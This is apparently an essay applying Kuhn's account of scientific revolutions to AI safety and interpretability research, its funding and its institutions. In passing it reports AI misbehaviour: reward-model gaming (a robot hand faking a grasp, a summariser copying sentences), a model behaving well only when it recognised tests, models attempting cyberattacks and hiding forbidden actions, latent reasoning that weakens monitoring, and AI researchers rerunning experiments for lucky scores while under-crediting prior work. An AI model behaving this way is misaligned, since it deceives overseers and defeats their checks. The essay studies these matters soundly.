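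Of the six people who wrote the 2020 essay, only Olah also co-wrote the 2021 paper. Olah had changed employers, so the others' absence does not show that they resisted transformers. The 2021 paper's first author, Nelson Elhage, had been a software engineer, and the second, Neel Nanda, had recently graduated in mathematics. An established researcher brought the main concepts and newcomers helped him apply them to transformers, so the case supports only half of Kuhn's prediction about career stage.

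### From simulated robots to chatbots

In the method that Paul Christiano and his colleagues published in June 2017, a person picks the better of two short clips of an agent, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If *R₁* and *R₂* are the total rewards it assigns to the clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

*P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))*

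For instance, if the first total is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent. The agent then learns by trial and error to maximize its predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

In September 2019 Christiano and two of his five original co-authors, with several new colleagues, applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model. People now compared pieces of text instead of clips. The main addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which already wrote fluent English that further training could spoil:

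*R = r − β log(π / ρ)*

Here *r* is the reward model's score for a piece of text, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to that text, *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives to it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Training the simulated robots had not required this penalty, because they began with no skills worth protecting.

Christiano and Jan Leike, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, were among the many co-authors of OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers had taken a little over two years to move from simulated agents to a first language model, and almost five years in total to reach a general assistant.

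One weakness of the method also persisted. In 2017 a simulated hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In 2019 a model trained to summarise articles mostly copied whole sentences, partly because the people judging them could quickly see that copied sentences were accurate. Both systems had learned to do what looked good to their judges. Someone who had studied this problem in robots would have known what to look for in a chatbot, as the prediction about skill implies.

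However, the move was not a hard test of the researchers' willingness to change. They wrote in the 2019 paper that people often express complex values in language, and that learning from preferences about language was essential to making the approach useful and safe. They wanted to study language, and they could have kept working with simulated robots.

### An institute that gave up most of its technical research

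For years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, worked mainly on agent foundations. In 2017 it began a largely unpublished programme that included a search for an alternative to gradient descent that would produce AI systems people could understand from the start. In December 2020 it announced that this work had gone more slowly than hoped and that it was looking for other approaches.

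In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It parted ways with its agent foundations team later that year. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, and its president, Nate Soares, published a book for general readers arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

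MIRI's leaders gave up on the institute's mathematical research because they judged the alignment problem too hard to solve in the time left. Transformers had not made the mathematics obsolete, since little of it depended on any architecture. The leaders had no technical replacement, which counts against Kuhn's claim that scientists abandon a paradigm only when they have an alternative, unless political work is an alternative to research. Yudkowsky gave up the research programme despite his long career, but he kept the beliefs about the danger of AI that had led him to start it.

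### Sharkey's history of interpretability

Interpretability researchers have changed their methods more often than the classes of model they study. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey of the interpretability company Goodfire explains these changes in Kuhn's terms. Mechanistic interpretability ("mech interp") is the effort to explain a network by breaking it into parts and working out what each part does. Sharkey thinks the field has had a paradigm from the start because it inherited one from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with artificial neural networks.

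Interpretability researchers inherited the idea that networks represent things and that a representation may be spread over many neurons. They also inherited methods from neuroscience. They look for the inputs that activate an artificial neuron most strongly, much as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did with brain cells in 1959, and they switch off parts of a network, much as neuroscientists disable parts of a brain by cooling or burning them. The two fields also have similar standards for a worthwhile result. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a cell in the human brain that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

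Sharkey distinguishes two smaller paradigms within this one, which he calls waves. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers had to convince sceptics that deep networks contained any intelligible structure. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this wave. Researchers had found them in artificial networks by 2016, and Olah drew attention to the difficulty they posed in 2018. Neuroscientists had been describing comparable cells since perhaps 1998, so researchers might not have been surprised if they had read the neuroscience more closely.

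The second wave began in 2022 with work on superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers then adopted sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping features. Neuroscientists had known the underlying method since the 1990s.

By 2025 Sharkey thought the second wave was in crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, although the approach depended on features. Small autoencoders missed some features, while larger ones split others into narrower pieces. Researchers had proposed separate ways of handling features that span several layers or several attention heads, but the proposals did not fit together. Results on practical tasks were mixed.

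The possible successor Sharkey described, parameter decomposition, splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for components that add up exactly to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input and each as simple as possible. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to remove it without affecting answers that do not use that fact. Sharkey warned that existing techniques were not yet robust enough to show that the idea worked, and that parameter decomposition did not amount to a third wave.

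Adam Shai replied to the post, doubting that the idea was so different. He rewrote one of Sharkey's paragraphs to describe an imaginary new paradigm called "activation decomposition", changing little but the name, and found that the argument still read well. He also asked what researchers should do differently if Sharkey was right that they had a paradigm. Sharkey answered that the question might have little practical importance. Another reader, TsviBT, asked what to call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for its most important parts, if not "pre-paradigmatic".

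Asking that last question comes close to conceding Sharkey's point, because a poor paradigm is still a paradigm. But Sharkey grants that interpretability may look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning rather than neuroscience. His waves are also short and loosely defined, so almost any popular method that runs into trouble could count as one. His own career is better evidence about Kuhn's predictions than his scheme of waves is. He helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field in 2022, and three years later he was openly questioning their foundations.

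### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Sharkey thought a result from Google DeepMind had set off the crisis. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to train the detector. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little compute, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

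Its members had good reason to hope for a different outcome, since one of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had led the development of two improved kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) the year before. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a similar disappointment in a related study. Its researchers repeatedly found promising results that disappeared when they compared SAEs with a strong, simple method, and they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

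In December 2025 the DeepMind team went further and gave up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Six of the eight authors had also co-written the negative results in March. The team would now choose a practical safety problem, find a measurable proxy task for it, and try the simplest methods first.

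The authors said they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging their progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say what level of error was acceptable or what a better score made possible. The authors still considered sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

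They modelled the new approach on work at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had never misbehaved in the company's usual tests, but this was because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Other researchers had already applied this technique, called steering, to recurrent models. Sparse autoencoders did no better at the task. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the example to argue that researchers should tie their work to such tasks.

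The team aims to know within about two weeks whether a new direction is working. That makes it far less patient than the physicists who studied the moon's perigee, whose patience Kuhn admired. Nanda and colleagues concede that some important discoveries may come only from undirected curiosity and that part of the field should work this way, but they think too many researchers already prefer that kind of work.

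They also considered the possibility that artificial general intelligence will be very different from language models. If the first truly dangerous systems arrive soon, they expect those systems to be fairly similar to current ones. If the systems arrive later, they think the habit of trying hard to understand the most advanced models of the day will adapt. They add that much interpretability research transfers poorly anyway. The team is therefore relying on its skills and judgement to outlast its particular methods, which is close to what Kuhn thought exemplars provide.

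Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda once dreamed of achieving the most ambitious version of the field's goal but now considers it "probably dead". An OpenAI researcher disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers were still finding simpler circuits that described models more faithfully.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) raised a different objection. It argues that interpretability research can be judged by what it teaches us about a model or by whether it improves a safety measure, and that anyone who tries to use both standards will end up using only the second. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than methods that don't, so they will often lose when the two are compared, and researchers will stop doing work that increases understanding but doesn't win that comparison.

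The essay's main example is a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The essay points out that the description may contain things that were never in the activation, and that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced the description. Both complaints are fair, and the developers acknowledge them. The essay's claim that the method fails by both standards is less convincing, because AI agents equipped with it beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the developers checked their main case studies by independent means. Kantamneni was also the first author of the study in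 which sparse autoencoders repeatedly did worse than simple methods, so he had moved on to a new technique within about a year.

DeepMind's decision did not end work on sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies, many of them from 2026. In one of these studies, which steered a model towards a chosen language, steering with a simple average of activations scored 84.5, while steering with sparse autoencoders scored 42.3. The two methods were applied to different layers, so the autoencoders may not be responsible for the whole gap.

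### The return to neurons

Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 essay on circuits and accepted superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and most of the field had wrongly blamed superposition for what were mostly the effects of poor architecture and weak tools. He and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data, but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

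Cammarata also reinterpreted the best-known evidence, a circuit he found with Olah in 2019. The 2020 essay had shown a car feature apparently spreading into several neurons that detected dogs, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. He thinks many neurons look polysemantic because they start with one job and extend it. For example, one neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

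Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a current language model, have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found fewer than 2 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, considered it crucial that Cammarata had worked on the research that made superposition well known.

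If Cammarata is right, the field treated a problem as a deep anomaly when better architectures and tools would have resolved it, as better mathematics resolved the problem of the moon's perigee. Engineers developed the improved architectures to make models more accurate, without interpretability in mind. A change of architecture can therefore make safety researchers' work easier as well as harder.

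Doubts about neurons are older than the circuits work. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* traces them to a 2013 study which found that single neurons in image networks were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. Researchers at the non-profit Transluce traced circuits through neurons in November 2025, before Cammarata returned to them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do, which removes one of the main reasons for training the autoencoders.

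Cammarata and four colleagues supplied more measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in its experts raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Another model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could distinguish text that activated a neuron from text chosen at random with 95 per cent accuracy.

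Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but many more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. In the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested, the share was about 18 per cent once inneratom-ai included an expert that is always active. These results suggest that a complete explanation of a large model would still be enormous. They do not refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Both groups used the same measure, and inneratom-ai invited Goodfire to find mistakes, so this is an ordinary scientific disagreement and not a case of incommensurability.

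Researchers at Anthropic had rejected neurons in 2023, but that month Anthropic also returned to them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times, it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

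Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples.

All this work used models with public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's research but regretted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to those companies' models.

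### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like DeepMind's a year earlier. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. Over the previous year, it had turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of how models think at more abstract levels.

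Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety researchers may therefore lose much of what they now read without any company announcing a latent-reasoning model. The loss would be gradual, which would give them more warning than a sudden switch to such a model, but would also make it easier to keep trusting a monitor for too long.

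The other main reason is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems, tried to hide forbidden actions, and misbehaved in other ways that someone has to explain. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers have tools for finding out.

MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, a profile on the research training programme's website, describes his doctorate in theoretical neuroscience and his leadership of a "Model Psych" team, which studies topics such as personas and introspection in language models. He had moved from the discipline that Sharkey regards as the field's parent to questions closer to psychology. His work on Sonnet 4.5 had helped persuade DeepMind to change course before the rest of his team did.

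### Who led the changes, and what they left for

These cases count against the prediction that long-committed researchers change last. Olah led the moves from image networks to transformers and then from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and Rajamanoharan publicly doubted a method they had helped develop. Nanda, who had worked on the first transformer circuits, announced DeepMind's change of direction. Cammarata reversed his interpretation of his own evidence after six years. Newcomers mattered too, but usually as colleagues of these researchers rather than as rivals who replaced them.

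The evidence is weaker than this list suggests. Interpretability had a handful of researchers at the start of the decade and has hundreds now, so its veterans have had much less time to form habits than Priestley had. They also all kept looking inside networks, and most kept using steering, probes and tests in which they changed part of a model to see what happened. Sam Bowman and Julian Michael likewise kept their experimental skills when they moved into safety from language research. Kuhn's prediction might still hold for a larger change that made these techniques useless.

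Kuhn's prediction that researchers abandon a method only when they have an alternative fits the first change of method but not the later ones. Researchers knew about polysemantic neurons for years, but stopped analysing networks neuron by neuron only when sparse autoencoders gave them a way round the problem. DeepMind's team could replace sparse autoencoders with linear probes for detecting harmful prompts, but had nothing to replace them for explaining a whole network, so it gave up that goal. MIRI had no technical replacement at all when it changed course. Some researchers stopped using sparse autoencoders at different times between 2025 and 2026, while many others kept using them, which fits Lakatos's account better than Kuhn's.

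Successful moves are also easier to find than failed ones. Olah and Christiano are well known partly because their moves worked, while someone who spent two years failing to apply an image-network method to transformers may have published nothing about it. A reader of DeepMind's announcement thanked Nanda for writing it because "most people pivot quietly". Team leaders are the most likely to explain their moves in public, so the written record probably exaggerates how often experienced people lead a change.

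| Case | What changed | Who moved | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks to transformers, 2020–21 | Model class | Olah, with mostly new colleagues | Features, circuits and the problem of polysemantic neurons |
| Simulated agents to language models, 2017–22 | Model class | Christiano and some of his original co-authors, with new colleagues | Learning a reward from people's comparisons, and the risk of fooling the judges |
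| MIRI, 2020–24 | Kind of work, from technical research to policy and communication | Its leaders; the agent foundations team left | Beliefs about the danger of AI |
| Neurons to sparse autoencoders, 2022–23 | Method | Olah's group, Sharkey and others | The search for features and circuits |
| DeepMind's pragmatic turn, 2025 | Method and goal | Nanda and most of the team behind the negative results | Probes, steering and experimental skills |
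| Return to neurons, 2025–26 | Method | Transluce, then Cammarata and some researchers at Anthropic | Circuit tracing and written descriptions of what components do |
| Anthropic's new priorities, 2026 | Goal | Lindsey's team | Study of activations, now for monitoring and investigations |

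## Funding and employment: where the comparison with Kuhn's scientific community fails

Olah, Nanda and Lindsey led their changes of direction while working for companies that could have stopped them. Kuhn had in mind scientists with more freedom. In the last chapter of his book, he asks why science progresses so steadily when philosophy and art do not seem to, and part of his answer is that scientists can largely ignore everyone else.

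### Kuhn's insulated scientists

Kuhn thought that no profession other than science does creative work so exclusively for its own members. Even the most abstract theologian cares more than a physicist does about what laypeople think. Because scientists in a field share the same standards, they can settle one problem and go on to the next without worrying about another school's objections.

Scientists can also choose problems that they expect to solve. Kuhn contrasted them with engineers, many doctors and most theologians, who often have to take on a problem because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve it. He added that social scientists tend to justify studying racial discrimination or the business cycle by the importance of the answer, and that natural scientists almost never justify their choice of problem this way. Earlier in the book, he had set medicine, technology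 and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside need.

Finally, scientists settle their own disputes. If an outside authority chose between paradigms, Kuhn wrote, the outcome "might still be revolution, but it would not be scientific revolution". He described a strong unwritten rule against appealing to heads of state or the public on scientific questions.

Some safety researchers openly break this rule. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to the risk then surged, and that the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. In this respect AI safety is closer to engineering than to chemistry. A chemist who appealed to the public about phlogiston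 would have looked odd, but an engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe has a duty to warn the people who cross it. Kuhn did say, however, that insulation is a matter of degree.

### Safety and ethics researchers

Kuhn advised identifying a community before asking what its members believe. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to do this for people who study the harms of AI. They distinguished safety research, on subjects such as deceptive systems and existential risk, from ethics research, on subjects such as fairness, accountability and current harms. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keyword. About 45 per cent matched only safety terms, 46 per cent matched only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent matched both.

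They then looked at co-authorship, which they considered a better sign of collaboration than citations. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links between co-authors were within one field. Given the sizes of the two groups, the figure would be about half if researchers chose co-authors without regard to field. Counting each shared paper as a step, 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels were shuffled.

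The divide is probably real but less complete than the first figure suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had worked on both safety and ethics. The separate figures for safety researchers (73.5 per cent) and ethics researchers (68.2 per cent) combine to give 83.1 per cent only if the calculation uses two groups rather than three, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 86.4 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist without any divide.

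The two groups disagree about which problems deserve attention. Ethics researchers often object that speculative catastrophes distract from the people AI is harming now, while some engineers object that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. This looks like the kind of dispute Kuhn described, but no new model class caused it. Anyone looking for such disputes after the spread of diffusion models would have to exclude those that already existed.

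A new kind of model would also affect the groups differently. An interpretability researcher would have much more to relearn than someone who audits a recruitment program for racial bias. The auditor compares the program's decisions about similar applicants, and can do this without knowing whether the program generates text from left to right.

Safety researchers form a close circle. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes people who work, live and date within a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It appeared in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research. Many safety researchers publish on the forum LessWrong instead of in journals. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the non-profit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Researchers in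 natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability reinvent existing methods.

Such people write mainly for one another, as Kuhn's scientists do, but they were educated very differently. Kuhn observed that science students rely on textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate work. He called this training narrower and more rigid than any other, except perhaps in orthodox theology. Many safety researchers instead learn from recent papers, a mentor and whatever models are available, often in a programme that lasts a few months. If textbooks cause some of the rigidity Kuhn described, safety researchers should be less rigid. In a small circle, news of a failed test can spread within days, and so can a research fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the opinions of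 Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

### Who pays for safety research

Most of the philanthropic money comes from a few donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), which appears on the website of the grant platform Manifund, lists 13 funders. Together they gave about $570 million in 2025 and will probably give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
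|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| The other eight | About $32 million | About $238 million |

These totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and several of the 2026 figures are guesses based on public statements. They still show that funding is concentrated, since Coefficient Giving provided about 72 per cent of the total in 2025 and should provide about 54 per cent in 2026.

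Organisations outside the AI companies often depend on those companies' success. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach of Hugging Face involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of such giving depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. FAR AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. One of its main supporters was a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies.

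In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. Chen suspects that several of the largest individual donors also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter reported the chatbot Claude's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher.

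Suppose that language models stop improving and companies have to look for another kind of model, as Scott Alexander imagined. Share prices would probably fall, and donations with them, just when safety researchers needed time and money to learn about an unfamiliar system. By contrast, neither Lavoisier's funding nor Priestley's depended on whether phlogiston existed. Lavoisier paid for his laboratory largely from his income as a tax collector, and Priestley had an aristocratic patron.

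Reliable figures for the share of safety research done inside companies are hard to find, partly because companies do not publish all of it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. This figure covers one week at one company, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety work.

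Donors do not always want researchers to choose solvable problems. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to found organisations that will take on critical problems "that no one owns". This is similar to how Kuhn's engineers and doctors choose problems. But DeepMind's interpretability team, which is inside a company, now looks for problems on which it can measure progress within weeks, which is closer to how Kuhn's scientists choose.

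Urgency also gives people a reason, unrelated to faith in a paradigm, to keep a poor method. A doctor with a very sick patient uses the best treatment available, even if it usually fails. Similarly, a company with no better monitor might keep one that catches half of a model's deceptions. An observer who saw only that the monitor was still in use might mistake the company's caution for the loyalty Kuhn described.

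### Companies decide what there is to study

Unlike oxygen, a new kind of model exists only if somebody pays to build it. Inception developed its diffusion models because customers want speed, and safety researchers can study such models partly because Google published the weights of one. The history of Coconut, the latent-reasoning prototype, shows how much depends on an employer. Its senior author, Yuandong Tian, was a research director at Meta until October 2025, when the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including his. Others have continued to study small versions of Coconut. Nothing suggests that Meta was judging latent reasoning, but a company can set back a kind of model without anyone having shown that it is worse.

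Safety researchers can also influence which models companies build, whereas chemists had no say in whether oxygen existed. Researchers who want developers to keep models' reasoning readable, for example, are trying to prevent a change of model class, for reasons that may be very good.

If a company did adopt a new design, outsiders might not know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. These steps would tell the public a good deal. But none of the three measurements concerns how a model works, so a company could report all of them faithfully while replacing written reasoning with vectors.

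Outsiders would then have to rely on small open models, as most of the researchers who tested safety methods on diffusion and latent-reasoning models did. Results from small models may not hold for large ones. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to study the best models. Language researchers had the same worry when they argued over whether to study GPT-3. But a job at a company does not guarantee access, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

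Companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched drafts for unflattering implications, and said people avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being "relatively well-insulated" from commercial aims, in much the sense Kuhn meant, but thought such insulation would be harder to achieve now.

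A result that one company keeps private cannot cause a crisis in the field. On Kuhn's account, chemists began to doubt phlogiston as more of them ran into the same difficulties. If three companies each find that a monitoring method fails on latent reasoning but don't publish the result, each may treat the failure as a problem with its own setup, and outsiders may keep recommending the method.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon set common standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan a standards body for AI safety, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Shared standards could help outsiders compare very different models. But if the standards required particular tests, companies might have to keep using those tests on models for which they no longer worked. A committee would have to change the tests,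 whereas Priestley could try other proportions of nitric oxide whenever he liked.

### Teams that employers close or reassign

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The company gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power already secured. Ten months later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic later that month to continue similar work.

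Other companies have done much the same with teams that worked on ethics or responsible AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, while it was adding OpenAI's models to its products, although it kept a separate office that set its rules for AI. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products. Universities close research groups too. In April 2024 Oxford shut the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the oldest centres for studying AI risk, after 19 years.

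Employees have some power because few people have their skills. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a single week in February when safety researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at the top companies. Leike's move shows that a well-known researcher may be able to take a line of work to a competitor, but a junior colleague whose manager has left may find this much harder.

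None of the researchers in these cases had exhausted their subject or found a better method. Kuhn thought that scientists find exactly where a paradigm fails by persisting with it, and a team that closes after ten months has little time to do this. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field's research directions, is more reassuring. It finds that directions rarely end outright. More often, other work absorbs them or they fade into the background. But it relies on published events, so it would miss work that a company stopped before anyone outside had heard of it.

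A company can also reassign researchers to a new kind of model within weeks, whereas Kuhn expected such a move to take up to a generation. A company that wants to sell a latent-reasoning model has a strong reason to find out whether it misbehaves, and can put its best safety researchers on the problem at once. The researchers still have to learn how the new model works, so the pivot penalty may apply to them too. Companies can also hire people who already know the new architecture, which may be quicker if they can learn to look for hidden faults.

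Commercial pressure is less helpful before the change. Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that should be useful soon. That is reasonable for a team that has to investigate misbehaving models today, but it gives low priority to a kind of model that nobody sells. I therefore think companies will tend to prepare too little for a new model class, but respond quickly when it arrives. Philanthropists could fund the preparation if they are willing to support research on models that may never matter.

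### AI systems as researchers

Companies now give research to AI systems as well as to people. In the week for which Anthropic reported how much of its research computing power went to safety, about 12 per cent went to AI-driven research and development, twice the share for safety. These systems have no jobs, reputations or grants to protect, so they offer a rough way to separate two possible causes of resistance, a career invested in old methods and training that makes old methods come to mind first.

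Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Each system had to improve its score on open-ended tasks such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. It decided which experiments to run and how to interpret them, while a fixed coding agent wrote the code. Each attempt allowed up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task for comparison. If *C(s)* is the amount of computing needed to reach a score *s*, then

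*multiplier = C(s) for the expert / C(s) for the AI system*

A system has a multiplier of 2 if it takes 10 hours to reach a score that took the expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5, the best system tested, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

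This is a strong result for normal science, since the tasks fixed both the problem and the standard of success. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality. Some used standard recipes, many combined known components, and a few changed a component substantially. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. But the experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the test does not show that AI systems are less inventive than people. Inventing something may have been a poor use of time with 40 hours and a clear score to improve.

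Two other results are more relevant to Kuhn's claim that scientists notice anomalies because they know precisely what to expect. When asked to predict an experiment's score from its description, the best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the limit set by random variation. They were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A researcher with this habit could easily mistake noise for a discovery or dismiss a real anomaly as noise.

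A new model class would also lack an agreed score. In a further test on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and the models' multipliers fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, directly tested whether two models could invent a new training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, then compared their results with a recent method they had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them better scores, and their reports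 barely acknowledged the earlier work they had used.

This suggests that a researcher can fall back on familiar methods without having a career to defend. But the comparison is harsh on the models. Epoch AI chose only one training method, a human idea that had succeeded, and no one counted the people who had tried to invent one and failed.

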